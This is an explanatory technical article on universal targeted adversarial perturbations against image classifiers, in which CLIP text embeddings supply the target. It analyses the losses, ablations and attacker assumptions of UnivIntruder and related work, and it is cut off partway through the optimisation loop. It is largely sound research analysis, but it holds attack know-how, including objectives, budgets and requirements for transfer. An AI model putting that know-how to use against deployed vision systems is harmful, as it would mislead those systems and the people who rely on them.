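# Text-specified targets in universal adversarial attacks guided by vision-language models

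## Adversarial perturbations, universal patterns and CLIP

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output. On a photograph, it is usually a faint pattern of lighter and darker pixels that a person barely notices. Attackers can compute a new pattern for every photograph or a universal perturbation, which is one fixed pattern that works on most photographs. Since about 2024, researchers have combined universal patterns with vision-language models, which place images and sentences in one mathematical space. The attacker names a class in words, such as "sea lion", and an optimiser produces one pattern that pushes any image towards that class. In *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025) computed such patterns from public images and CLIP, a public vision-language model. They tested the patterns on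 ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Classifiers that the attack had never accessed assigned up to 85% of the test images to the chosen class.

That number is odd against the background of older work, in which forcing a chosen label on an unfamiliar classifier almost never succeeded.

### Perturbations, budgets and the gradient step

The subject goes back to *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), in which Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues searched for the slight image change that most increased a network's prediction error. This change caused misclassification both in that network and in a second one trained on different data.

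Why should a change that small matter? Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, blamed the near-linear behaviour of neural networks, and *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) restates their argument in one line. If a model scores an image $x$ with weights $w$, then adding a perturbation $\eta$ gives

$$w^\top(x+\eta) = w^\top x + w^\top \eta .$$

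The attacker makes the last term as large as possible by moving every pixel by the same small amount ε in the direction of its weight's sign. Take a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values, and suppose every weight has magnitude 0.001. With ε = 12/255 the score moves by about 7. Random signs at the same strength would nearly cancel and move it by something like 0.02. So the damage comes from coordination across pixels, hardly at all from the size of any single change. (Researchers still disagree on whether linearity is the full explanation, partly because less linear classifiers have not turned out to be more robust.)

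The perturbation budget ε is the largest change allowed to any pixel value. It is written as a fraction of 255 because image files store brightness on a scale from 0 to 255. At ε = 12/255, a pixel with value 100 can change to anything from 88 to 112. The formula for this limit is $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$, where δ is the perturbation.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong label. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model outputs a class or description that the attacker chose in advance. For one image $x$, a classifier $f$ and a target $y_t$, the targeted objective is

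$$\min_{\delta}\ \ell\big(f(x+\delta),\,y_t\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon ,$$

where the loss ℓ is low when the model gives the target high probability. For a universal pattern the attacker keeps the constraint and averages the loss over a whole distribution of images $X$:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim X}\Big[\ell\big(f(x+\delta),\,y_t\big)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon .$$

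The second objective does not require success on every image, so its solution is a compromise. Researchers measure the solution's quality by the attack success rate, the share of perturbed images that receive the target output.

The standard way to solve either problem is projected gradient descent, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put at the centre of the field. The gradient of the loss shows, for each pixel, whether raising the value would raise or lower the loss. The attacker moves every pixel a fixed step α in the direction that lowers the loss, then cuts back whatever has left the budget:

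$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon]}\big(\delta-\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta L)\big).$$

For an untargeted attack, the minus sign becomes a plus and the loss uses the true label. The example below shows one step on an invented image of three pixels. *X-Transfer Attacks* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) uses ε = 12/255 and α = 0.5/255 for universal patterns, and the example uses the same settings. Pattern values below are in units of 1/255.

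| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current pattern | 11.8 | −4.0 | −12.0 |
| Gradient on image A | −0.5 | 0.10 | 0.6 |
| Gradient on image B | −0.1 | −0.06 | 0.8 |
| Average gradient | −0.3 | 0.02 | 0.7 |
| After the step | 12.3 | −4.5 | −12.5 |
| After clipping | 12.0 | −4.5 | −12.0 |

At pixel 2, image B needs a higher value and image A a lower one, but a universal perturbation applies the same value to both. The average gradient is slightly positive, so the step lowers the value, which works against image B. The sign operation also discards magnitude, so an average gradient of 0.02 moves its pixel as far as a gradient of 0.7 would. Starting from zero, a pixel needs at least 24 such steps to reach the edge of the budget.

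Mądry and colleagues restarted this procedure 100,000 times from random points around single test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without extreme outliers. This is decent evidence that the method doesn't miss much, though they tested it on small images and on perturbations for one image at a time.

### One image, every image, or a generator

Papers on "universal" attacks use the word loosely. A perturbation computed for one image fits only that image, so attacking a new image requires another optimisation with access to a model's gradients. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) notes that an attacker needs the exact input to compute such a perturbation, whereas a universal perturbation works without access to it. Once a universal perturbation has been computed, the attacker only has to add it to each new image.

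A perturbation generator falls between optimising a perturbation for each image and using one fixed pattern for all of them. It is a neural network that the attacker trains once and then runs on each image to produce a perturbation, which may differ from image to image. Xu and colleagues group generators and fixed patterns together as "sample-agnostic" attacks. This is fair as a description of the computation per image, since neither needs fresh optimisation for each new image, but less fair when comparing success rates. A generator can adapt its output to the picture, whereas one fixed pattern has to work on a beach, a face and a page of text with the same pixel values, so a given success rate is harder to reach with a fixed pattern.

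### Transfer, and why a chosen label rarely survives it

The gradient step requires access to a model's internals, which companies seldom provide. An attacker could instead send the system trial images and observe its outputs, but Xu and colleagues estimate that a targeted attack usually takes 5,000 to 50,000 queries when the system returns only labels. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on a surrogate model, whose gradients are available, and then tries it on a separate victim model.

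Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, measured how well adversarial perturbations transfer between networks. They took 100 ImageNet photographs that five well-known networks all classified correctly, computed a separate perturbation for each photograph on one network (the surrogate), and tested the results on the other four. Untargeted attacks transferred well, and the other networks kept the right label on only 5% to 39% of the images. Targeted attacks produced the chosen label every time on the surrogate, but at most 4% of the time on the other networks (top-1), or 10% when counting any of the top five labels. The average pixel change was about 23 on the 255 scale, nearly double the *largest* change that ε = 12/255 permits, and increasing it further did not improve targeted transfer.

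Their explanation is geometric. They took a plane through one photograph in the space of all images and, for each network, coloured every point by the label the network assigned. The border of the region with the correct label nearly coincided across the five networks, so a step that leaves that region on one network tends to leave it on the others. Beyond that border the maps disagreed. Any one plane contained at most 21 of the 1,000 labels, and the networks' gradients were almost at right angles to each other. An untargeted attacker only needs to cross a border that the models share, while a targeted attacker has to land in a particular region whose position differs from model to model. The maps come from a single image, so they illustrate this explanation more than they establish it, but the measured rates are consistent with it.

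Later work did not close the gap. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) reports an expected targeted transfer rate that averaged 0.02 and did not exceed 0.6 for any starting image. *Watch What You Pretrain For* (2022) hypothesises that transfer falls as the target gets more precise. An attack on a ten-class image classifier picks one of ten labels, whereas an attack that aims to make a speech recogniser output five particular English words picks one of roughly 10²⁶ transcripts. If this is right, image attacks that use whole sentences as targets may transfer poorly.

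Using more surrogates did help. When Liu and colleagues optimised each perturbation against four networks at once, a fifth, held-out network gave the chosen label for 11% to 46% of images, depending on which network they held out. The pixel changes were somewhat larger, about 30 on average. A perturbation that must work on several models can depend less on the quirks of any one.

### CLIP: two encoders and one space

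CLIP, short for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training, is an OpenAI model that Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) presented in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. Its image encoder $E_I$ and text encoder $E_T$ turn their inputs into embeddings, which are vectors in a shared space, whereas an ordinary classifier has a fixed list of outputs. CLIP rescales every embedding to length one, so the dot product of two embeddings equals the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

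Radford and colleagues trained the two encoders together on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. Each training step used a batch of $N$ = 32,768 pairs. Write $s_{jk}$ for the cosine similarity between image $j$ and text $k$. The contrastive loss is

$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{jj}/\tau}}{\sum_{k}e^{s_{jk}/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{jj}/\tau}}{\sum_{k}e^{s_{kj}/\tau}}\right].$$

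The first fraction is the probability the model assigns to image $j$'s own caption among all captions in the batch, and the second is the probability of caption $j$'s own image among all images. Lowering the loss pulls true pairs together and pushes mismatched ones apart. The temperature τ, learned during training, controls how strongly differences in similarity affect these probabilities. Radford and colleagues capped the multiplier 1/τ at 100. At that cap, an image with similarity 0.30 to one text and 0.25 to another gets odds of about 148 to 1 in favour of the first, so small rotations of an image embedding can change which text the model favours.

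To classify an image, the user writes out the class names, embeds each one, and picks the nearest:

$$F(x)=\arg\max_{k}\ \mathrm{sim}\big(E_I(x),\,E_T(y_k)\big).$$

With this method, called zero-shot classification, the best CLIP model reached 76.2% top-1 accuracy on ImageNet, equal to the original ResNet-50 (a widely used image classifier), without using any of the 1.28 million labelled photographs in ImageNet's training set. The prompt "A photo of a {label}." beat the bare label by 1.3 points on ImageNet, and averaging the embeddings of 80 different templates added another 3.5. Wording matters partly because some labels are ambiguous. For example, "crane" can mean a bird or a machine, and ImageNet contains both. CLIP was also weak on satellite images, traffic signs and counting objects, so it presumably gives less reliable guidance to an attacker who names a target in one of those areas.

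Radford and colleagues point out that the zero-shot rule is a linear classifier whose weights come from the text encoder. This matters for attacks because any phrase yields a weight vector and can therefore replace the class label in the targeted objective. The similarity is a smooth function of the pixels, so the gradient step works as before.

### Why one pattern can override many images

*Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) showed that good universal patterns exist. This was not obvious, because photographs differ enormously and a change that pushes one over a decision boundary has no evident reason to do the same to another. The method is untargeted and goes through a set of images one by one. If the current pattern already changes an image's label, the method moves on to the next image. Otherwise, it computes the smallest extra change that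 would push the image over the boundary, adds it to the pattern, and shrinks the result to fit the budget. It repeats the pass until the pattern changes the labels of enough images in the set.

Patterns trained on 10,000 images with a budget of 10/255 changed the top label on 78% to 94% of 50,000 validation images, depending on which of six networks was attacked. A pattern trained on only 500 images, fewer than one per class, still fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of unseen images. The patterns also transferred between networks, with fooling rates between 39% and 74%. All of these figures are for untargeted attacks, in which the attacker does not choose the new label.

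Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues looked for the cause in the shape of the decision boundaries. For each of many images, they computed the smallest change that flips its label, which points straight at the nearest boundary. These changes were concentrated in a small part of the space, which suggests that the boundaries near different images face in related directions. A random vector drawn from the 100 main directions fooled nearly 38% of images that had not been used to find those directions, while a random vector of equal length from the full space fooled 10%. Their optimised pattern reached about 85% at the same length, so the shared directions account for a good part of the effect and the careful choice among them for the rest. Retraining a network on perturbed images reduced the success rate of a newly computed pattern only from 93.7% to 76.2%, and further rounds of retraining brought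 no more improvement.

In that paper, most of the fooled images were assigned one of a handful of labels, even though the method set no target. This does not fully fit an explanation based only on decision boundaries. The paper suggested that these labels may occupy large regions of image space. Another possible explanation is that the pattern itself contains features that the network associates with those labels.

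In *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) argue that when a universal pattern is added to a photograph, the network responds to the pattern as the dominant features and to the photograph as noise. People naturally see the photograph as the content and the perturbation as the noise.

They tested this by feeding a network the photograph alone, the pattern alone, and the sum of the two, and recording all 1,000 class scores each time. They then compared how strongly the photograph's scores and the pattern's scores correlated with the sum's. To check this measure, they first added pairs of ordinary photographs. In 445 of 1,000 pairs, the blend received the label of one of its two photographs, and the higher correlation identified which one in 96% of those cases. As a control, they added random noise to a photograph,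 and the sum's scores still followed the photograph's, with a correlation of 0.91 at moderate noise. When they added a universal pattern for "sea lion" instead, the sum's scores followed the pattern's, and their correlation with the photograph's dropped close to zero. An untargeted universal pattern also outweighed the photograph, though by less.

Perturbations computed for a single image behaved differently. They still changed the label, but the network's scores for the perturbed image resembled its scores for the original photograph more than those for the perturbation alone. The perturbation carried little information for the network on its own, and it seems to work only in combination with the image it was made for.

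The objection that a successful targeted pattern is bound to look dominant is only partly right, because success requires one score to be the highest, whereas the correlation covers all 1,000 scores. A stronger objection is that the main analysis uses one photograph, one target class and one network (VGG19), with the other cases in a supplement.

The second test is more convincing because its prediction could easily have failed. If photographs are mere background, it should hardly matter which ones the attacker uses to compute the pattern. Zhang and colleagues computed targeted patterns for eight classes from ImageNet's own training images and from three unrelated collections, one of which consists of scenes rather than objects. On GoogLeNet, the targeted success rate on ImageNet test images stayed between 58.9% and 60.0% whichever collection they used. Results for the other networks varied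 somewhat more but supported the same conclusion. Plain white images and pure random noise did worse, however, so the description of photographs as "noise" shouldn't be taken literally. Apparently, the pattern has to be computed against the clutter of real scenes to work as well. This matters in practice because an attacker doesn't need the victim's training data and can use any decent collection of public photographs instead.

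Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, found further evidence that universal patterns act as features. They cut targeted universal patterns into patches and found that the patches that worked best on their own were the ones a person could recognise as the target, such as parts of birds or cats' heads. A universal pattern also stayed partly effective when shifted sideways, while a perturbation made for one image did no better than chance after a shift of more than eight pixels.

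The features in these patterns seem largely specific to the model they were made for. When Zhang and colleagues applied their "sea lion" patterns to other networks, between 35% and 83% of images changed label, but fewer than 2% were labelled as sea lions. The exception was between VGG16 and VGG19, which have nearly identical designs, where the targeted rate was 14% in one direction and 45% in the other. Many of the targeted rates were below 0.1%, the rate expected from random guessing among 1,000 classes.

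Park and colleagues measured the same narrowness in a different way. They added perturbations towards random target classes to training images, relabelled each image with its target, and trained a new network on this apparently mislabelled data. The network must have learned from the perturbations whatever it got right on clean photographs. It reached 74.5% accuracy over ten classes when trained with perturbations made for single images, but only 23.2% with universal ones, where guessing gives 10%. Accuracy fell as more images shared each pattern, to 57% with eight images per pattern and 22% with 32. Universal patterns also transferred less well than single-image ones to both networks they tested.

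A universal pattern with a chosen target therefore faces two handicaps, and such patterns barely worked on classifiers trained in the ordinary way. Researchers use CLIP as the surrogate in the hope that a model trained on 400 million captioned images relies on features that many other models share. Huang and colleagues make roughly this argument when they cite CLIP's strong zero-shot performance as a reason to expect transfer across domains and tasks.

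## How a class name becomes an optimisation target

The attacker runs the class name through CLIP's text encoder once and uses the resulting embedding as a fixed target while optimising the perturbation. Published attacks differ mainly in how they score a perturbed image against that target. The simplest score is the cosine similarity between the image's embedding and the text embedding. More elaborate scores average over several wordings of the name, include the names of other classes, or compare the change in the image's embedding with the difference between two text embeddings.

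### Similarity to a single text

For targeted patterns, Huang and colleagues maximise the average similarity between the perturbed images and one text $t$:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim X}\Big[\mathrm{sim}\big(E_I(x+\delta),\,E_T(t)\big)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon .$$

This is the universal objective with a similarity in place of the classifier's loss, and the attacker solves it with the same signed and clipped steps. The formula contains no list of classes, so $t$ can be a word, a caption or a whole sentence. Huang and colleagues wanted an objective that would work on any CLIP-style encoder, whatever its architecture, embedding size or training loss. It matched universal attacks designed specially for CLIP, which they had not expected.

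In 2021, people used the same gradient to generate pictures from text. VQGAN+CLIP, a popular method at the time, adjusted an image until its CLIP embedding closely matched the prompt's. It could redraw the whole picture, whereas an attacker has to leave the photograph looking unchanged.

Early attacks with text targets worked on one image at a time. *Adversarial examples for the OpenAI CLIP in its zero-shot classification regime* (Fort, 2021) attacked CLIP about a week after its release, using CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Fewer than 100 gradient steps typically gave the chosen class a probability above 90%. Fort then reworded the class names without changing the images. CLIP classified an airplane perturbed towards "frog" as a "toad", and another perturbed towards "deer" as an "animal that lives in the forest and has antlers". Long descriptions worked much less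 well, and a success rate would have been more useful than the individual cases the post shows. Still, these cases suggest that the perturbation moves an image towards a region of meaning that several phrases share.

Two months later, in *Pixels still beat text*, Fort pasted handwritten class names onto the same photographs. With the correct name on each, CLIP labelled all 10,000 test images correctly, but a pixel perturbation still flipped the label easily. In a side experiment, Fort perturbed only the pixels of a "deer" sticker, pushing them towards "automobile", and then moved the sticker to other photographs. In the two examples shown, the probability of "automobile" rose slightly, but CLIP still chose the new photograph's real class. So a text target doesn't make a perturbation universal, and the attacker still has to average over many images.

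Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, measured how close to a text an image can get. Their main attack minimises one minus the cosine similarity, with 7,500 steps of projected gradient descent per image. They took 100 ImageNet photographs and paired each with a random class name. The encoder was ImageBind, which adds sound, thermal images and other inputs to a CLIP embedding space. (*Breaking the Illusion* (2025), which proposes a defence, illustrates the same objective with the target "a man in a prison cell".)

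| Image and text | Mean cosine similarity | Images given that text as their top-1 label |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph and its own class name | 0.29 | 67% |
| Photograph and a random class name | 0.09 | 0% |
| The same random pairs, attacked at ε = 1/255 | 0.57 | 93% |
| Attacked at ε = 4/255 | 0.87 | 100% |
| Attacked at ε = 16/255 | 0.96 | 100% |

A change of a single brightness level was enough for 93% of the images. This was the easiest setting for an attack, though, because the attackers had the encoder itself and computed a new perturbation for each image.

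### The gap between images and texts

The figure of 0.29 in that table is surprisingly low for two encoders that supposedly share a space. It means that a photograph and its own class name are about 73 degrees apart, while a photograph and a random name are about 85 degrees apart.

CLIP's training loss depends only on the differences between similarities in a batch. If every similarity rises by the same constant, the constant cancels between the numerator and denominator of both fractions in the loss, which doesn't change. Training has to bring a photograph closer to its own caption than to other captions, but it can leave photographs and captions in separate regions of the embedding space. In practice they tend to be separate, which researchers call the modality gap. Small differences in similarity are still enough for classification because CLIP multiplies similarities by up to 100. At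 that maximum, the difference between 0.29 and 0.09 gives odds of almost 500 million to one.

An attacked image at 0.96 is therefore outside the range of ordinary photographs. Zhang, Jha and colleagues report that in every white-box experiment, their perturbed inputs were closer to the target than the target's genuine counterpart was.

Whether the attacker needs this closeness depends on what the victim does with the embedding. The same researchers also built an attack that uses no gradients and instead sends trial images to the encoder. When they stopped it once the label had changed, it succeeded on 98% of images with an average similarity of only 0.26, slightly below that of a genuine pair. Image generators were harder to mislead. Pictures generated from these embeddings almost never showed the target, but 38% did when the attack continued until the similarity reached 0.37.

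For a universal pattern aimed at ordinary classifiers, crossing the gap between image and text embeddings may be a waste. Moving an image towards texts in general raises its similarity to "hen", but also to "rooster" and "truck". A victim model that has never processed text presumably has no matching region, so this part of the gain shouldn't transfer, even though the plain cosine objective includes it.

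### Several wordings of one name

A prompt has some meaning of its own besides the class name. "A blurry image of a hen" and "a photo of a hen" have different embeddings, and a pattern optimised against the first might spend part of its budget on blur. Xu and colleagues put each name $y$ into $K$ templates, among them "a photo of a [concept]" and "a pixelated version of a [concept]", and average the results:

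$$\bar{t}_y=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}E_T\big(\mathrm{template}_k(y)\big).$$

Suppose two templates give the embeddings (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), where the first coordinate stands for the hen and the second for image quality. Their average is (0.8, 0), which points purely towards the hen. The average is shorter than either embedding, but this has no effect because cosine similarity ignores length.

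Xu and colleagues did not test the attack without templates. The best evidence for averaging over templates comes from Radford and colleagues, who found that it raised CLIP's ImageNet accuracy by 3.5 percentage points. The gain for an attacker is probably modest, because Fort's perturbations for one word already worked for its synonym. Averaging can't resolve an ambiguous name such as "crane", because every template contains the same word.

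### Adding the other class names

A classifier outputs whichever class scores highest, so a high similarity to the target doesn't guarantee the target label. Suppose the target is "hen", and a pattern raises an image's similarity to "hen" from 0.20 to 0.30 and its similarity to "rooster" from 0.20 to 0.31. The cosine objective improves, but the classifier labels the image "rooster".

To prevent this, Xu and colleagues add negative concepts, the names of the non-target classes. If $s_t$ is the similarity to the target and $s_1,\dots,s_M$ are the similarities to the $M$ negatives, the loss is

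$$L=-\log\frac{e^{s_t}}{e^{s_t}+\sum_{i=1}^{M}e^{s_i}} .$$

The fraction is a softmax, which converts the similarities into probabilities that add up to one. Raising all similarities equally leaves it unchanged, so the attack can no longer lower the loss by moving images closer to texts in general. However, the attacker has to know or guess the victim's list of classes.

Fort's 2021 loss was already a cross-entropy over all ten CIFAR-10 class names, and Zhang, Jha and colleagues had also used non-target labels in their query-based attack. But both methods computed perturbations for one image at a time.

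How the loss treats the rivals depends on whether the similarities are scaled before the softmax. CLIP multiplies them by a learned factor of up to 100, but the formula that Xu and colleagues print has no such factor. The table below uses four invented similarities. "Push" is the rate at which the loss falls as that similarity rises, so a negative push means the gradient step lowers the similarity.

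| Class name | Similarity | Probability, no factor | Push, no factor | Probability, factor 100 | Push, factor 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hen (target) | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| Partridge | 0.25 | 0.26 | −0.26 | 0.007 | −0.67 |
| Monkey | 0.20 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.00005 | −0.005 |
| Truck | 0.10 | 0.22 | −0.22 | about 0 | about 0 |

Without the factor, the four probabilities are nearly equal and the gradient pushes all three rivals down with similar force. This is close to maximising the target's similarity minus the average similarity to all names. With a factor of 100, the gradient acts almost entirely on the partridge, the only rival still near the target.

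The missing factor also puts a ceiling on the probability. A cosine lies between −1 and 1. Even if the image had similarity 1 to the target and −1 to each of ImageNet's 999 other names, the target's probability would be

$$\frac{e^{1}}{e^{1}+999\,e^{-1}}\approx 0.0073 ,$$

or about 0.7%. The true limit is lower, since 999 different names can't all point directly away from the target. Fort must have used some larger scale, because with ten names the same calculation gives a limit of 45%, and his attacks reached more than 90%.

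A low ceiling doesn't stop the optimisation, because Xu and colleagues use Adam, an optimiser that rescales each gradient by its recent size. A loss that changes little can therefore still produce full-sized steps. But the scale factor determines whether the optimisation pushes the pattern away from all 999 other names or mostly from the nearest few. Similar classes are the main difficulty on ImageNet, which has separate classes for hen, rooster and partridge. Neither the loss nor the algorithm in the paper includes a temperature or scale, so the published success rates could come from either behaviour.

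### From embeddings to directions

The last refinement replaces positions in the embedding space with differences between positions. Xu and colleagues take a photograph $x$ from a public collection, its label $y$ and its perturbed version $\hat{x}$, and compute an image direction and a text direction:

$$D_x=E_I(\hat{x})-E_I(x),\qquad D_{y_t}=E_T(y_t)-E_T(y).$$

The method computes a direction for each negative concept $y_i$ in the same way, as $E_T(y_i)-E_T(y)$. The cosine similarities between $D_x$ and all the text directions then replace $s_t$ and $s_1,\dots,s_M$ in the softmax loss. The directional objective moves a photograph of a monkey in the direction the text embedding moves when "monkey" becomes "hen", whereas the plain objective moves it towards "hen" itself. The method therefore needs labelled public photographs, though their labels need not appear in the victim's list.

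A two-dimensional example shows the difference. Let the source text be (0, 1), the target text (1, 0) and the clean image (0.6, 0.8), so the text direction is (1, −1). If a pattern moves the image to (0.8, 0.6), the image direction is (0.2, −0.2), which is parallel to the text direction. The directional similarity is therefore 1, while the plain similarity to the target is 0.8. The table also includes a much shorter and a much longer move.

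| Perturbed image | Similarity to target | Similarity to source | Directional similarity | CLIP's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.62, 0.785) | 0.62 | 0.785 | 0.99 | Source |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.00 | Target |
| (1, 0) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.95 | Target |

The directional score doesn't depend on how far the image moves. The first pattern barely moves the image and doesn't change its label, but it scores 0.99. The third moves the image all the way to the target text but scores lowest. Minimising a loss built on this score therefore doesn't guarantee that any image crosses a decision boundary.

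The attack may work partly because of the random rotations, shifts and patches that Xu and colleagues apply during the computation. Their algorithm applies these changes only to the perturbed copy, then subtracts the embedding of the untouched photograph. The resulting image direction therefore combines the effects of the pattern and a random distortion. The distortion would mask a weak pattern, so a high score still requires the pattern to move the embedding far. This is an inference from the algorithm, and nobody seems to have tested it separately.

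### Does subtraction cancel bias?

Xu and colleagues justify directions by the biases of the public images. Suppose many of them have a slight blue tint. A pattern optimised on plain embeddings might learn to compensate for the blue, which is useless or harmful on photographs without it. If the tint shifts the embeddings of the clean and the perturbed image by the same vector $b$, subtraction removes it:

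$$\big(E_I(\hat{x})+b\big)-\big(E_I(x)+b\big)=D_x .$$

The argument depends on that "if", and imperfect cancellation distorts the score more when the pattern has moved the image less. In the two-dimensional example, ignoring the rescaling to length one, suppose the tint adds 0.10 to the first coordinate of the clean image but only 0.05 to that of the perturbed one. The subtraction then leaves a remainder of −0.05, which changes the image direction from (0.2, −0.2) to (0.15, −0.2) and lowers the score only from 1 to 0.99. But if the pattern has so far moved the image by just (0.02, −0.02), the same remainder changes the direction to (−0.03, −0.02) and the score falls to −0.20.

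The two shifts may also be unequal. In experiments by Zhang, Benz and colleagues, a targeted universal pattern dominated a classifier's response to the photograph. If CLIP's image encoder behaves similarly, the tint has its full effect on the clean embedding and very little on the perturbed one. Subtracting would then introduce the bias with the opposite sign. The additive assumption would be least accurate when the pattern is strong, although the move between the two embeddings is long by then, which limits the damage.

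The subtraction also affects the optimisation less than the formula suggests. Because the clean embedding doesn't depend on the pattern, subtracting it would leave the gradient unchanged if the score were a plain dot product with the target direction and there were no softmax. The subtraction affects the gradient through the softmax weights and the division by the length of $D_x$. Because of this division, an image that the pattern has moved a tenth as far gets a gradient ten times as large, at the same angle. Directions may therefore help partly by giving more weight in the average to photographs that the pattern moves less, an effect unrelated to tints.

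### How much negatives and directions contribute

Xu and colleagues removed one component of the attack at a time and measured targeted success on classifiers the attack had not used. They used a perturbation budget of 32/255, which is visible on close inspection and nearly three times the 12/255 that Huang and colleagues use. Each dataset, including CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes), had one target class. The table gives top-1 success rates in percent for four families of classifiers.

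| Dataset and target | Version of the attack | ResNet | VGG | MobileNet | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, "ship" | Full | 98.5 | 93.0 | 96.3 | 98.8 |
| | Without negatives | 81.4 | 64.7 | 83.7 | 71.2 |
| | Without directions | 98.4 | 92.9 | 97.8 | 98.8 |
| CIFAR-100, "bicycle" | Full | 95.3 | 90.9 | 95.6 | 97.4 |
| | Without negatives | 71.3 | 61.9 | 76.4 | 77.4 |
| | Without directions | 90.1 | 80.3 | 86.2 | 91.0 |
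| ImageNet, "hen" | Full | 77.6 | 65.8 | 85.2 | 63.5 |
| | Without negatives | 20.4 | 16.3 | 25.0 | 13.6 |
| | Without directions | 66.8 | 45.1 | 70.7 | 48.7 |

Negatives matter most on ImageNet, where success on ResNets falls from 77.6% to 20.4% without them. Only the random transformations matter more there, with success on ResNets falling to 2.4% without them. The large effect of negatives on ImageNet would make sense if near rivals are the problem, since a list of 1,000 classes has far more of them than a list of ten. Even the full attack doesn't eliminate these rivals. Averaged over 23 ImageNet classifiers, "hen" was among the top five labels for 95% of images but first for only 67%. The three datasets also differ in resolution, target class and public images, so the size of the class list may not account for the whole difference.

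The version without negatives still gets 20% on ImageNet, where random guessing would give 0.1%, so similarity to a single text carries over to classifiers that have never processed text. Xu and colleagues present this version as the way earlier transfer attacks used CLIP.

Directions bring a smaller gain, of 11 to 21 points on ImageNet and 5 to 11 on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10 they hardly matter, and results for MobileNets were slightly better without them. Xu and colleagues attribute the CIFAR-10 result to low bias in the public images. That can't be the full explanation, because they used the same public collection, Tiny-ImageNet, for CIFAR-100, where removing directions did hurt. Perhaps a slightly misdirected pattern still moves images into the target class when there are only ten classes, or perhaps "ship" is an easy target.

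Another of their experiments fits the bias account better. When they reduced the number of public images for CIFAR-100, directions became much more important. Accidental features shared by a few photographs don't average out, so a method that removes them should help most when there are few photographs. But a method that gives more weight to photographs the pattern has barely moved should also help most then, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

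In principle, directions should also help with the gap between images and texts. Xu and colleagues don't make this argument, and their results give it little support. If the gap is a constant offset between the two regions, subtracting one image embedding from another removes it, and so does subtracting one text embedding from another. Both directions then describe a change of content, so they are easier to compare across the gap than two positions. But the gap belongs to the CLIP model, and Xu and colleagues used the same CLIP model for every dataset. If closing the gap were the main benefit, removing directions should have lowered the success rate on CIFAR-10 as well, at least on VGG networks, where it was 93% and high enough for a drop to show.

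However, the negatives may already have had this effect, since the softmax loss doesn't change when all similarities rise by the same amount. Testing this would require removing directions from an attack that has no negatives, and the published ablations don't include that combination.

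## Computing one pattern from one CLIP model or many

Once the attacker has chosen a loss, a loop computes the pattern by repeatedly adding it to some photographs, measuring the loss on the surrogate and changing the pattern slightly. This easily produces a pattern that works on the surrogate, but making it work on other models is much harder because the gradient updates fit the pattern to any quirk of the surrogate that lowers the loss. To address this, Xu and colleagues use a single CLIP model and randomly distort every perturbed image before it reaches the model. Huang and colleagues switch between CLIP models without distorting the images.

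### What the attacker has to know

UnivIntruder, the attack by Xu and colleagues, needs no gradients from the victim model, no queries to it and none of its training images. The attacker does need a public CLIP model, a public collection of labelled photographs and a rough idea of the victim's task, including its image resolution. The most demanding assumption is that the attacker knows the victim's complete list of class names, which the attack uses as the source of its negative concepts.

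For a classifier trained on ImageNet, the list of class names is public, but a company could keep its own list private or publish a vague version. Xu and colleagues therefore tested two kinds of wrong list. In the first, they rephrased the names, so that "airplane" became "jet-powered aircraft". The largest drop was on ImageNet, where success on VGG networks fell from 65.8% to 61.0%. In the second, they added 1,000 irrelevant names from ImageNet-21K, a larger collection that includes ImageNet's 1,000 classes. This lowered success by at most 1.2 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, where the added names outnumber the nine real non-target names by more than a hundred to one, success on VGG networks rose from 93.0% to 95.9%.

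Since extra names do little harm, an attacker who doesn't know the class list could presumably use a broad vocabulary that happens to contain most of it. Neither test shows whether this would work, because both kept every true class in some form. The only evidence on missing names comes from the version with no negatives, which did far worse on ImageNet.

The public photographs are a weaker requirement. The attack used Tiny-ImageNet for both CIFAR datasets, and for ImageNet it used ImageNet-21K without the 1,000 classes that the victims recognise. Xu and colleagues call these collections "out-of-distribution", which slightly overstates the difference for ImageNet-21K. The classes differ, but the photographs come from the same parent collection as the victims' training photographs, so they probably have a similar style and composition.

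### The loop with a single CLIP model

The surrogate is ViT-B/32, a fairly small CLIP model from the open-source project OpenCLIP. Its weights stay fixed, and only the pattern changes. One step of the loop goes as follows:

1. Draw 64 random photographs $x_j$ and their labels from the public collection.
2. Add the current pattern δ to all of them.
3. Distort each perturbed photograph with its own random transformation $r_j$.
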